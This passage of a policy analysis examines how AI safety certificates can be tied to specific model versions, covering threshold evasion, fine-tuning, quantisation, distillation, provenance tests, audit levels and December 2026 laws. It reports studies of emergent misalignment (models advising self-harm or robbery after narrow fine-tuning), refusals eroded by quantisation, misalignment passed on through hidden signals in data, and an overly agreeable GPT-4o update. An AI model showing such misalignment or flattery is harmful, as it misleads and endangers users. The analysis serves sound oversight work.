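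A regulator would have to combine the three companies' records and recognise that they concern the same customer. Erben and colleagues discuss rules that would require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. They estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other countries or would have to enforce its rules abroad. O'Gara and colleagues write that developers are getting better at training one model across distant clusters, making it harder to determine which chips were used.

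Developers can also divide the work over time or between companies. One company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publish its weights, and a partner could then train it further with another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the exemption for free resources, the partner would count only its own share. Casper and colleagues therefore treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They also suggest counting anything the same developer openly released within, for example, the six months before the new project began.

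These rules would not catch two companies that cooperate without a formal agreement, or one that waits seven months. A possible remedy is a lower threshold for further work on a model that has already passed the main threshold. A California bill took this approach, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The lower threshold would not have helped in the example, because the published model was still below the main one.

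Separate limits on cost and compute make evasion harder, because staying under one can mean exceeding the other. For example, a developer could save compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model, but this would raise the project's cost.

### A thought experiment: credits for evaluated compute

Because compute is measurable, a regulator could in principle let companies trade credits for training compute used on safety-evaluated models. For example, a rule could require that 80% of each company's training compute go into models that have passed a set of safety evaluations. A company would earn one credit for every 10²⁴ FLOP used to train such models, and companies that fall short could buy credits from others. This would be a book-and-claim system, because the credits would trade separately from the models.

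Laboratory A trains models with a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and evaluates all of them. It earns 90 credits, needs 72, and has 18 to sell. Laboratory B trains one model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and evaluates nothing. It needs 16 credits, buys them from A, and releases its model. Both have complied, and about 82% of their combined compute is "evaluated", but nobody has tested B's model, whose training compute was twice the EU threshold.

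Credit trading works better for carbon dioxide than for model safety. A tonne has practically the same effect on the climate wherever a factory emits it, so cutting a tonne in Norway can make up for an extra tonne in Brazil. Credits could therefore suit the emissions from the electricity that AI chips use. They could not offset the risk from dangerous models, because one developer's safety tests do nothing to stop someone from using another developer's model to make a weapon.

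If ten models each have a small chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance is close to the sum of the ten, so lowering any of them helps. This is an argument for credits, but evaluated FLOP are a poor measure of how much the risk has fallen. Suppose that all ten models used the same amount of compute, and that nine each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster while the tenth has a 10% chance. Evaluating the nine safer models would earn 90% of the possible credits but could reduce the total risk by at most 0.9 percentage points. Evaluating the tenth would earn 10% of the credits and could reduce the risk by up to 10 points.

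A regulator could award more credits for testing riskier models, but it would need to know which models were risky, and that is a large part of what the evaluations are meant to find out. The developer of the tenth model might also suspect that the model would fail, and would then have the strongest reason to buy credits instead of testing it.

The best argument for credits is that they could pay for more evaluation capacity. A small developer may be unable to afford skilled testers, secure facilities and good private test sets. Selling credits could help independent evaluators expand, much as certificates help fund sustainable aviation fuel. The extra capacity could later make it cheaper for B to test its own models.

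The money would have to pay for evaluations that would not have happened otherwise. If A had always planned to test its models, B's purchase would only add to A's profits. Straub and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in renewable electricity certificates. A direct fee on large training runs, paid into a fund for independent evaluators, would avoid this problem more easily than a market in credits.

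Credits could also supplement a minimum requirement, as in controlled mass balance. Every developer above the threshold would have to test its own model, and the credits would fund additional work, such as research into better tests. B could then advertise that it had helped fund safety research, but it could call its model "evaluated" only after someone had tested that model.

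## Which changes to a model should end its certificate?

Ending a certificate whenever anything in the certified system changes would make routine maintenance almost impossible, although the rule is easy to apply because any change produces a new hash. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different configuration codes in two months. If each code had needed an eight-day outside evaluation, like SecureBio's of GPT-5.5, certifying those two months of service would have required more than three and a half years of evaluation.

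At the other extreme, a certificate could last as long as the product keeps its name. One issued for deepseek-chat in May 2024 would then have covered ten documented releases over nineteen months, although most of them did not exist when the certifier ran the tests.

A workable rule has to identify which changes affect safety results, and the size of a change is a poor guide to this.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

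*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even told users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

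Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found it after training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open coding model with 32 billion parameters and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3–10.1%), close to the 4.7% Betley and colleagues had reported for that model.

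Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and expressed each change as

Δ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ (1 − *r*₀)

where *r*₀ is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*₁ is the rate afterwards. If a model deceives users in 20% of answers before and 60% after, Δ is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so the model has moved halfway from its old rate to the worst possible one.

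The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Qwen's small change may be due to its unusual architecture, which let the adapter reach only part of the network. The team trained each combination once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

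They found that models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so a rule that ends a certificate after any fine-tuning would apply to many harmless updates. They also found that a narrow retest can miss the damage. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers commonly use, but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, but raised deception by 0.31.

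Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a stable effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported a similar cure, in which 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. A provider that repairs a model this way should test it again before relying on its old certificate.

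### Quantisation

Quantised copies often run on phones and laptops, and the person who makes one may have no connection to the original developer. After preregistering the main tests, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their four-bit copies.

The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, and its four-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising danger. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An AI judge found that harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The rise estimated from Kaya's own labels was larger, at 19.4 points, but had a wide margin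 of error (6.0 to 33.4). The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effect. They shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift. Another common four-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. The effect therefore depends on how the software rounds each weight, so testing one four-bit copy does not certify another.

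Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses in some formats. Nine of 51 combinations of model and format kept or improved their writing-quality scores while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A company that checked only writing quality would probably have approved them. The largest models tested had about seven billion parameters, and AI systems judged the answers, so the figures may not carry over to leading commercial models.

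Averages across models can hide these effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refuse safe requests. The average barely changed, from 18.6% for the original models to 19.1% for the four-bit versions, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

Eight-bit copies look much safer to treat as equivalent, because none of these three studies found a large change in refusal rates at eight bits. But in one of Kaya's tests, the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts differed between the original and the eight-bit copy, with changes in both directions roughly cancelling out. A certificate that states an overall refusal rate could still hold after this conversion, but one that states the model refuses a particular request might not.

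A provider can also quantise the KV cache, the temporary results a model stores while processing a conversation. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache and 65.0% with a four-bit one, but only 34.7% with a two-bit one. The weights and their hash were the same throughout, so a certificate has to record the cache's precision separately.

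### Merging, distillation, prompts and tools

A merged model needs its own evaluation, even if both parents have certificates.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, is harder to judge because the student's training data may look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* extends the subliminal-learning experiments from favourite animals to misalignment. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder), but training on the remaining numbers could still make a student misaligned. If a certifier withdraws a teacher's certificate, that teacher's students therefore need new tests.

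Prompts and filters can change a model's test results without changing its weights, as Claude Opus 5's child-safety scores showed. New tools can matter even more, because they let a model act. Suppose testers find that a model can describe a cyberattack but cannot carry one out. If the provider later gives it a command line and internet access, that finding no longer applies, even though the weights are the same.

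### Two checkpoints with one name

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The first completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 6 of 10. If a regulator restricted models that succeeded more than half the time, the restriction would apply to the second checkpoint but not the first.

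The samples are too small to show that the second checkpoint was more capable. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even so, anyone who quotes a score for "Mythos Preview" needs to say which checkpoint produced it.

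### Where existing rules draw the line

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is one third of a legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it is not a strict cut-off.

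The AI Act itself uses a different test for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide which emergency patients to treat first. These systems need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test depends on a change's effect, but people can disagree about whether a particular change affects compliance.

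The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models combines light and full assessments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of models with systemic risk choose trigger points for lighter evaluations, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or new tools. They must repeat the full risk assessment if their reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, or if the way the model is used or built into other systems changes substantially.

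The Code also relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must present no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The last condition matters because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may score the same on a capability benchmark.

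The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek approval for changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the modifications, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new marketing submission. Such plans suit regular retraining on new patient data, but they are less helpful for a general chatbot, whose developer cannot list every way people will use it.

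Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous skill | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the prompt, filters, routing, tools or similar parts | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

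The component trigger covers changes that the Commission's compute figure misses, such as rewriting a prompt, which uses no training compute. It also requires little enough of providers to be practical for routine maintenance. But Abraham and Bucknall do not specify how large a shift should set off the first two triggers. They also warn that providers may tune their systems to the known test prompts and let behaviour drift on other prompts.

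### One fine-tune under every rule

Suppose a company downloads an open model with 200 billion parameters and uses it to build software that helps hospitals prioritise emergency patients. Later the company fine-tunes the model on ten million tokens of example conversations in which the assistant always does what the user asks. The model then stops refusing harmful requests.

If the original developer trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original training. The fine-tune used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/800,000 of the Commission's one-third threshold. To exceed that threshold, the company would have to train on more than eight trillion tokens.

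| Rule | Does the fine-tune trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Any changed bit | Yes, but so would a change with no effect on safety |
| One third of training compute | No, so the company does not become a provider of the model |
| Substantial modification | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, for example because the assessment relied on refusals |
| Code of Practice | It would probably require a new full assessment if a signatory did this to its own model, but the company is not the model's provider |
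| FDA change plan | A plan would not cover it unless it listed this kind of retraining; if it did, the result would depend on the tests in the plan |
| Capability trigger | Yes, if someone repeats the refusal test |
| Drift trigger | Probably, if the fixed prompts include harmful requests |
| Component trigger | No, because its list of parts does not include the weights |

The one-third figure is meant to decide who has a provider's duties. It is useful for that because a company can estimate its compute before it starts training, and a hobbyist who adapts a model at home does not take on a large developer's obligations. But it is a poor measure of safety, since training on nine trillion tokens of harmless text would exceed it even if the model behaved exactly as before.

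The FDA's approach could also fail here. If the plan allowed retraining and required only that the software rank patients accurately, the new model might pass. Domingues and colleagues' results suggest that the plan should also include tests of behaviour outside the task.

Capability triggers fit this example best, but someone has to run the tests after every change to the weights. Cheap screening could make that testing affordable. Kadadekar built a screen that compares the wording of a model's refusals before and after quantisation. It flagged all ten of the most worrying combinations (the nine already described and one borderline case) and cleared 23 of the 45 altered models. He calibrated it on the same models, so it would need recalibrating for use elsewhere.

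A threshold also has to allow for chance. In the earlier example of a model that refused 970 of 1,000 requests, two honest runs could differ by about 15 refusals, so a rule that ended the certificate after a drop of five would raise many false alarms. If each version were compared only with the previous one, ten updates that each lowered the refusal rate by one percentage point could all pass, despite a total drop of ten points. Each new version should therefore be compared with the certified one.

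A sensible certificate would list each claim separately, along with the parts of the system it depends on. A new filter would then suspend only the claims that rely on filtering, while new weights would suspend every claim about the model's behaviour until someone repeated the tests.

### Finding an undeclared parent

These rules only work if people know that a model is a modified version of another. The modified model's maker can declare this in a signed record, such as C2PA's. But most model descriptions on Hugging Face don't list a parent model, and a company that has broken a licence has a reason to hide the parent.

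Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only ordinary access to a model. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's habits intact. The tester sends the same random text openings to the suspected child and parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token:

*μ* = matching tokens ÷ number of prompts

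Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester repeats the comparison between the child and several control models. Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 1,800 of 3,000 prompts, or 60%, and matches the closest control on 45%. The gap is about 12 times its standard error, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The tester reports a family link only if the child matches the suspected parent more often than it matches any control, by a statistically significant margin in each case.

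Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real links. With more informative prompts, 500 per model gave similar accuracy. Increasing the number of random prompts found more real links but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

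The choice of controls strongly affects accuracy. In the more varied of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, using only four randomly chosen controls reduced the share of correct matches to less than 10%. Two medical models may agree often because they learned from similar texts, so a tester needs other medical models for comparison. Extensive retraining can also hide a link, and the study did not test cases where makers deliberately disguise a model's origin. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which returns a set of possible parents that should include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

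A match shows only that two models are related. A regulator can use matches to identify which products to examine after someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, but each product still needs its own test, because later training may have removed the backdoor or added other problems.

### After the weights are public

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can delay an update until testers have finished. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers for hosted services and left open models to future work.

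A certificate for an open model can therefore cover only the published file and a stated set-up. The developer can make it more useful by also testing versions without safeguards. If testers fine-tune away the refusals and the model still cannot help design a dangerous virus, that result is some evidence about the many copies from which users will remove the refusals. The result would not apply to a copy that someone had trained further on virology.

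## Who issues the certificate, and what does the law require?

A certifier can vouch for one version of a model, for the method a company uses to develop its models, or for the company as a whole. A hospital that buys a "certified" language model needs to know which of these the certifier examined, because each supports different conclusions about the model the hospital uses.

### Certifying a model, a method or a company

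An artefact certificate shows that one snapshot, in a stated configuration, passed certain tests. If the hospital can show that it uses the same configuration, the results apply to its own system.

A process certificate shows that a development method meets a standard. The method might require a safety test before every release, or a second engineer's approval for every change to a filter. Such a certificate can stay valid through many updates, but the hospital has to trust that the company followed the method for the current version.

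An organisation certificate covers how a company manages risk, including who can stop a release and how staff investigate incidents. The best-known standard for such certificates in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work, much as ISO 9001 does for quality. The hospital can conclude from the certificate that its supplier has a procedure for assessing AI risks, but not that any particular model passed a test. The certificate stays valid even if the supplier replaces the model.

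Under the EU AI Act, the conformity assessment of a high-risk system covers both the provider's quality-management procedures and the system's technical documentation, which must state the version and include dated, signed test reports. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so a declaration of conformity may rest on the provider's judgement alone. Outside bodies take part in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices that already need outside approval.

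Audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, can cover all three. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the later dates assume heavy investment.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How they link the audit to the deployed system | Cost and readiness |
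|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, for a few weeks or months | Mostly the company's word | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | All the company's activities, for years | Continuous monitoring for changes | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
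| AAL-4 | Everything, on the assumption that the company may try to deceive them | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

A supplier could truthfully call its model "audited" after an AAL-1 audit, even though nobody outside the company would have confirmed that customers receive the tested version. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

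### The case for certifying each version

Patients are exposed to the configuration their hospital uses, however good the company behind it is in general. OpenAI had safety procedures when it released its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025. A certificate for the company's management system could have stayed valid throughout, but a certificate for the earlier version would at least not have covered the update.

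Outsiders can also check an artefact certificate more easily than a certificate about a company. If a certifier states that a model snapshot refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, another tester with access to that snapshot can repeat the test. A finding that a company has a healthy safety culture rests on interviews and judgement, so a second auditor could reach a different conclusion without showing that the first was wrong.

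Companies can also influence the standard by which auditors judge them. The campaign group ARI claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. If auditors assess a company only against its own policy, the company can pass by weakening that policy. A company could also lower the pass mark for a model, but an artefact certificate that states the test and the score makes the change visible.

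Certificates for versions can also cover small companies. A law aimed at the largest developers would probably not cover the firm that accidentally removed an open model's refusals while fine-tuning it for emergency departments. The firm's product could still harm patients, and a rule that required testing the product would apply regardless of the firm's size.

### The case for overseeing the company

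*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most earlier proposals instead applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That month OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more compute on each answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan say it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason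 not to look for them.

A law about models also has to define when a model is new. If every small change to the weights counted, developers would constantly have to file disclosures, but a looser definition might miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having each covered company report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. The company would also have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

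Some risks do not come from a released model. A spy could steal an unpublished training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what someone could do with both.

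Brundage and colleagues give similar reasons for auditing whole companies. Developers keep many internal models, customised versions and previews, so auditors may find the best-known product safe but overlook a riskier one. A company can also protect its public service well but store its weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditors approved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a maker's later actions do not usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself because its failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted model is like the bank's product in that the provider can change it at any time. But a published file of weights is more like the drug, because the developer cannot alter the copies that people have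 downloaded. The comparison therefore supports company oversight for hosted services and artefact certificates for open models.

A developer might try to avoid oversight by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies build frontier models that such tricks would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those companies' systems.

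### How far the two sides disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to put less emphasis on rules about models and uses, not abandon them, and they offer their views in an "exploratory rather than dogmatic spirit". Their main concern is which companies a law should cover, rather than what a certificate should contain. They even suggest that a covered company should publish an up-to-date specification of intended behaviour for every model or system it offers to the public. A law could treat safety tests the same way, by covering companies based on their spending and requiring them to link every configuration they serve to a dated evaluation.

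Brundage and colleagues explicitly combine the two approaches. They want auditors to examine the whole company, but they also want each certificate to name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. The listed authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, along with Mavroudis, who worked on *Referential Security*, and Bucknall, who worked on *Silent Updates*. The paper cautions that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the overlap does not prove that they agree, but it makes two opposing camps hard to identify.

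The remaining dispute is largely about priorities. The hospital mostly needs to know whether its own configuration passed. A government worried about stolen weights or dangerous internal projects needs to know about the company, and would learn little from a flawless certificate for the company's public chatbot. When skilled auditors are scarce, the time they spend on one question is not available for the other.

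### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the following rules requires a company to prove to its customers that the deployed version is the one that was evaluated, though the EU's rules come closest.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company show that the versions match? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In part: documents must identify the version, but providers often assess themselves |
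| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | No explicit proof, but evaluation records must be up to date |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | In part: reports must describe the versions on offer |
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed; the state's criteria are due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; the register is due by January 2029 | No |
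| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not among the reported commitments |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a declaration of conformity with an unambiguous reference that makes the system identifiable and traceable. A hash would work well, but a provider could use a version number instead. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

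The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, document adversarial testing and keep their technical documentation current. The European Commission can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it, so it could compare the model with the provider's records, but ordinary customers have no such right.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must tell the Commission's AI Office which versions they offer and how risks and safeguards differ between them. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must also arrange independent outside evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

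California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer itself judges whether a change requires a new report. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly presented an earlier model's test results as those of a later model might therefore break the law, but someone would have to discover the discrepancy before the law could be enforced.

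California's other two laws regulate auditors. Under AB 1405, the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Under SB 813, the state will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organisations". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit is closer to certifying a process than a snapshot. The law does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and the state does not endorse any model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the United States.

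An earlier version of SB 813 would have made the link between model versions much more important. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models themselves. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if the model held a certificate at the time, though the plaintiff could have challenged that presumption. Developers would then have had a strong financial reason to keep records showing that the model that caused the harm was the certified one, and plaintiffs would have had a reason to look for unrecorded changes. Under the final law, an audit is merely relevant to such a case and does not settle it.

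New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which concern the organisation. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a stricter scheme, in which a self-regulatory organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

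### When the company pays its own auditor

A legal duty to hire an auditor would not guarantee an honest audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied such a duty in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

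The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Some auditors sold reports for as little as $200–$300, often less than the measurements would have cost, so they were probably inventing some of the numbers.

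The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
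- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

The engineers also made unannounced checks at some of the other plants to measure honesty under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same auditor's reports differed between the two. This suggests that the reform changed the reports by changing auditors' incentives, rather than by attracting more honest people.

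The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

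An AI version could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If an evaluator falsified ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none would be repeated is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The second team would need the same model snapshot and configuration, so reliable version records would help to check evaluators as well as developers. Without them, an evaluator whose result did not hold up could blame a model update, and nobody could disprove it.

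Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised organisations. Auditors in other fields may face limits when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees, but an AI evaluator with only four or five possible clients could hardly stay below that. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to future models, so even those who take no money from them may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

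SB 813 lets designated auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A company could still hire a more lenient auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider such a rule insufficient and want research into other arrangements, such as having insurers or a regulator-controlled fund pay the auditor. They do not recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

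They also recommend a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with the companies they audit. An early version of AB 1405 would have required 12 months, but the official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

In early 2023, the UK government's RTAU interviewed experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and sustainability for a review of certification. It found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature. Standards and reliable ways of testing against them had to come first. Accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where governments impose strict requirements, but this alone does not show that certification is the reason.

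RTAU also warns of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers compete by being easy to satisfy. Undeserved certificates can then make buyers distrust the good ones as well. The review recommends a process for handling complaints and removing certifiers that perform badly. AB 1405 partly follows this advice, since people will be able to report misconduct and the state can remove an auditor from the register. RTAU also recommends entry requirements high enough to ensure competence but low enough to admit new firms with better methods.

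### Verification between rival states

Within one country, an auditor can study a company's secrets under a confidentiality agreement, and a court can punish the company for lying. These safeguards are much weaker between rivals such as the United States and China. Each government may suspect the other of helping its companies cheat, and may fear that foreign inspectors will steal model weights. Koonin (2026) argues that the difficulty of verification makes enforcing controls on frontier AI fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

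Existing laws make inspections even harder. Brundage and colleagues note that China requires companies to store important data locally and get approval before sending it abroad, while US export controls and investment reviews can also block access. As of January 2026, they knew of no independent organisation that had tested a Chinese system before its release.

Rivalry also changes which evidence is convincing. Company policies and staff interviews are central to an organisation certificate, but a hostile government could forge the policies and coach the staff. Cryptographic evidence requires less trust in people, but with a zero-knowledge proof, the computer running the secret model still has to process the questions, and a state may not want to show a rival its most revealing questions about biological weapons. A TEE could hide the questions, but the two states might not both trust the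 chip, especially if it came from a company in one of them.

Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 with such agreements in mind. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of chips to look for tampering. If a state had altered 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Several audit teams would use different tools and suppliers, so that corrupting one team would not be enough. AAL-4 would also include short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who revealed undeclared compute.

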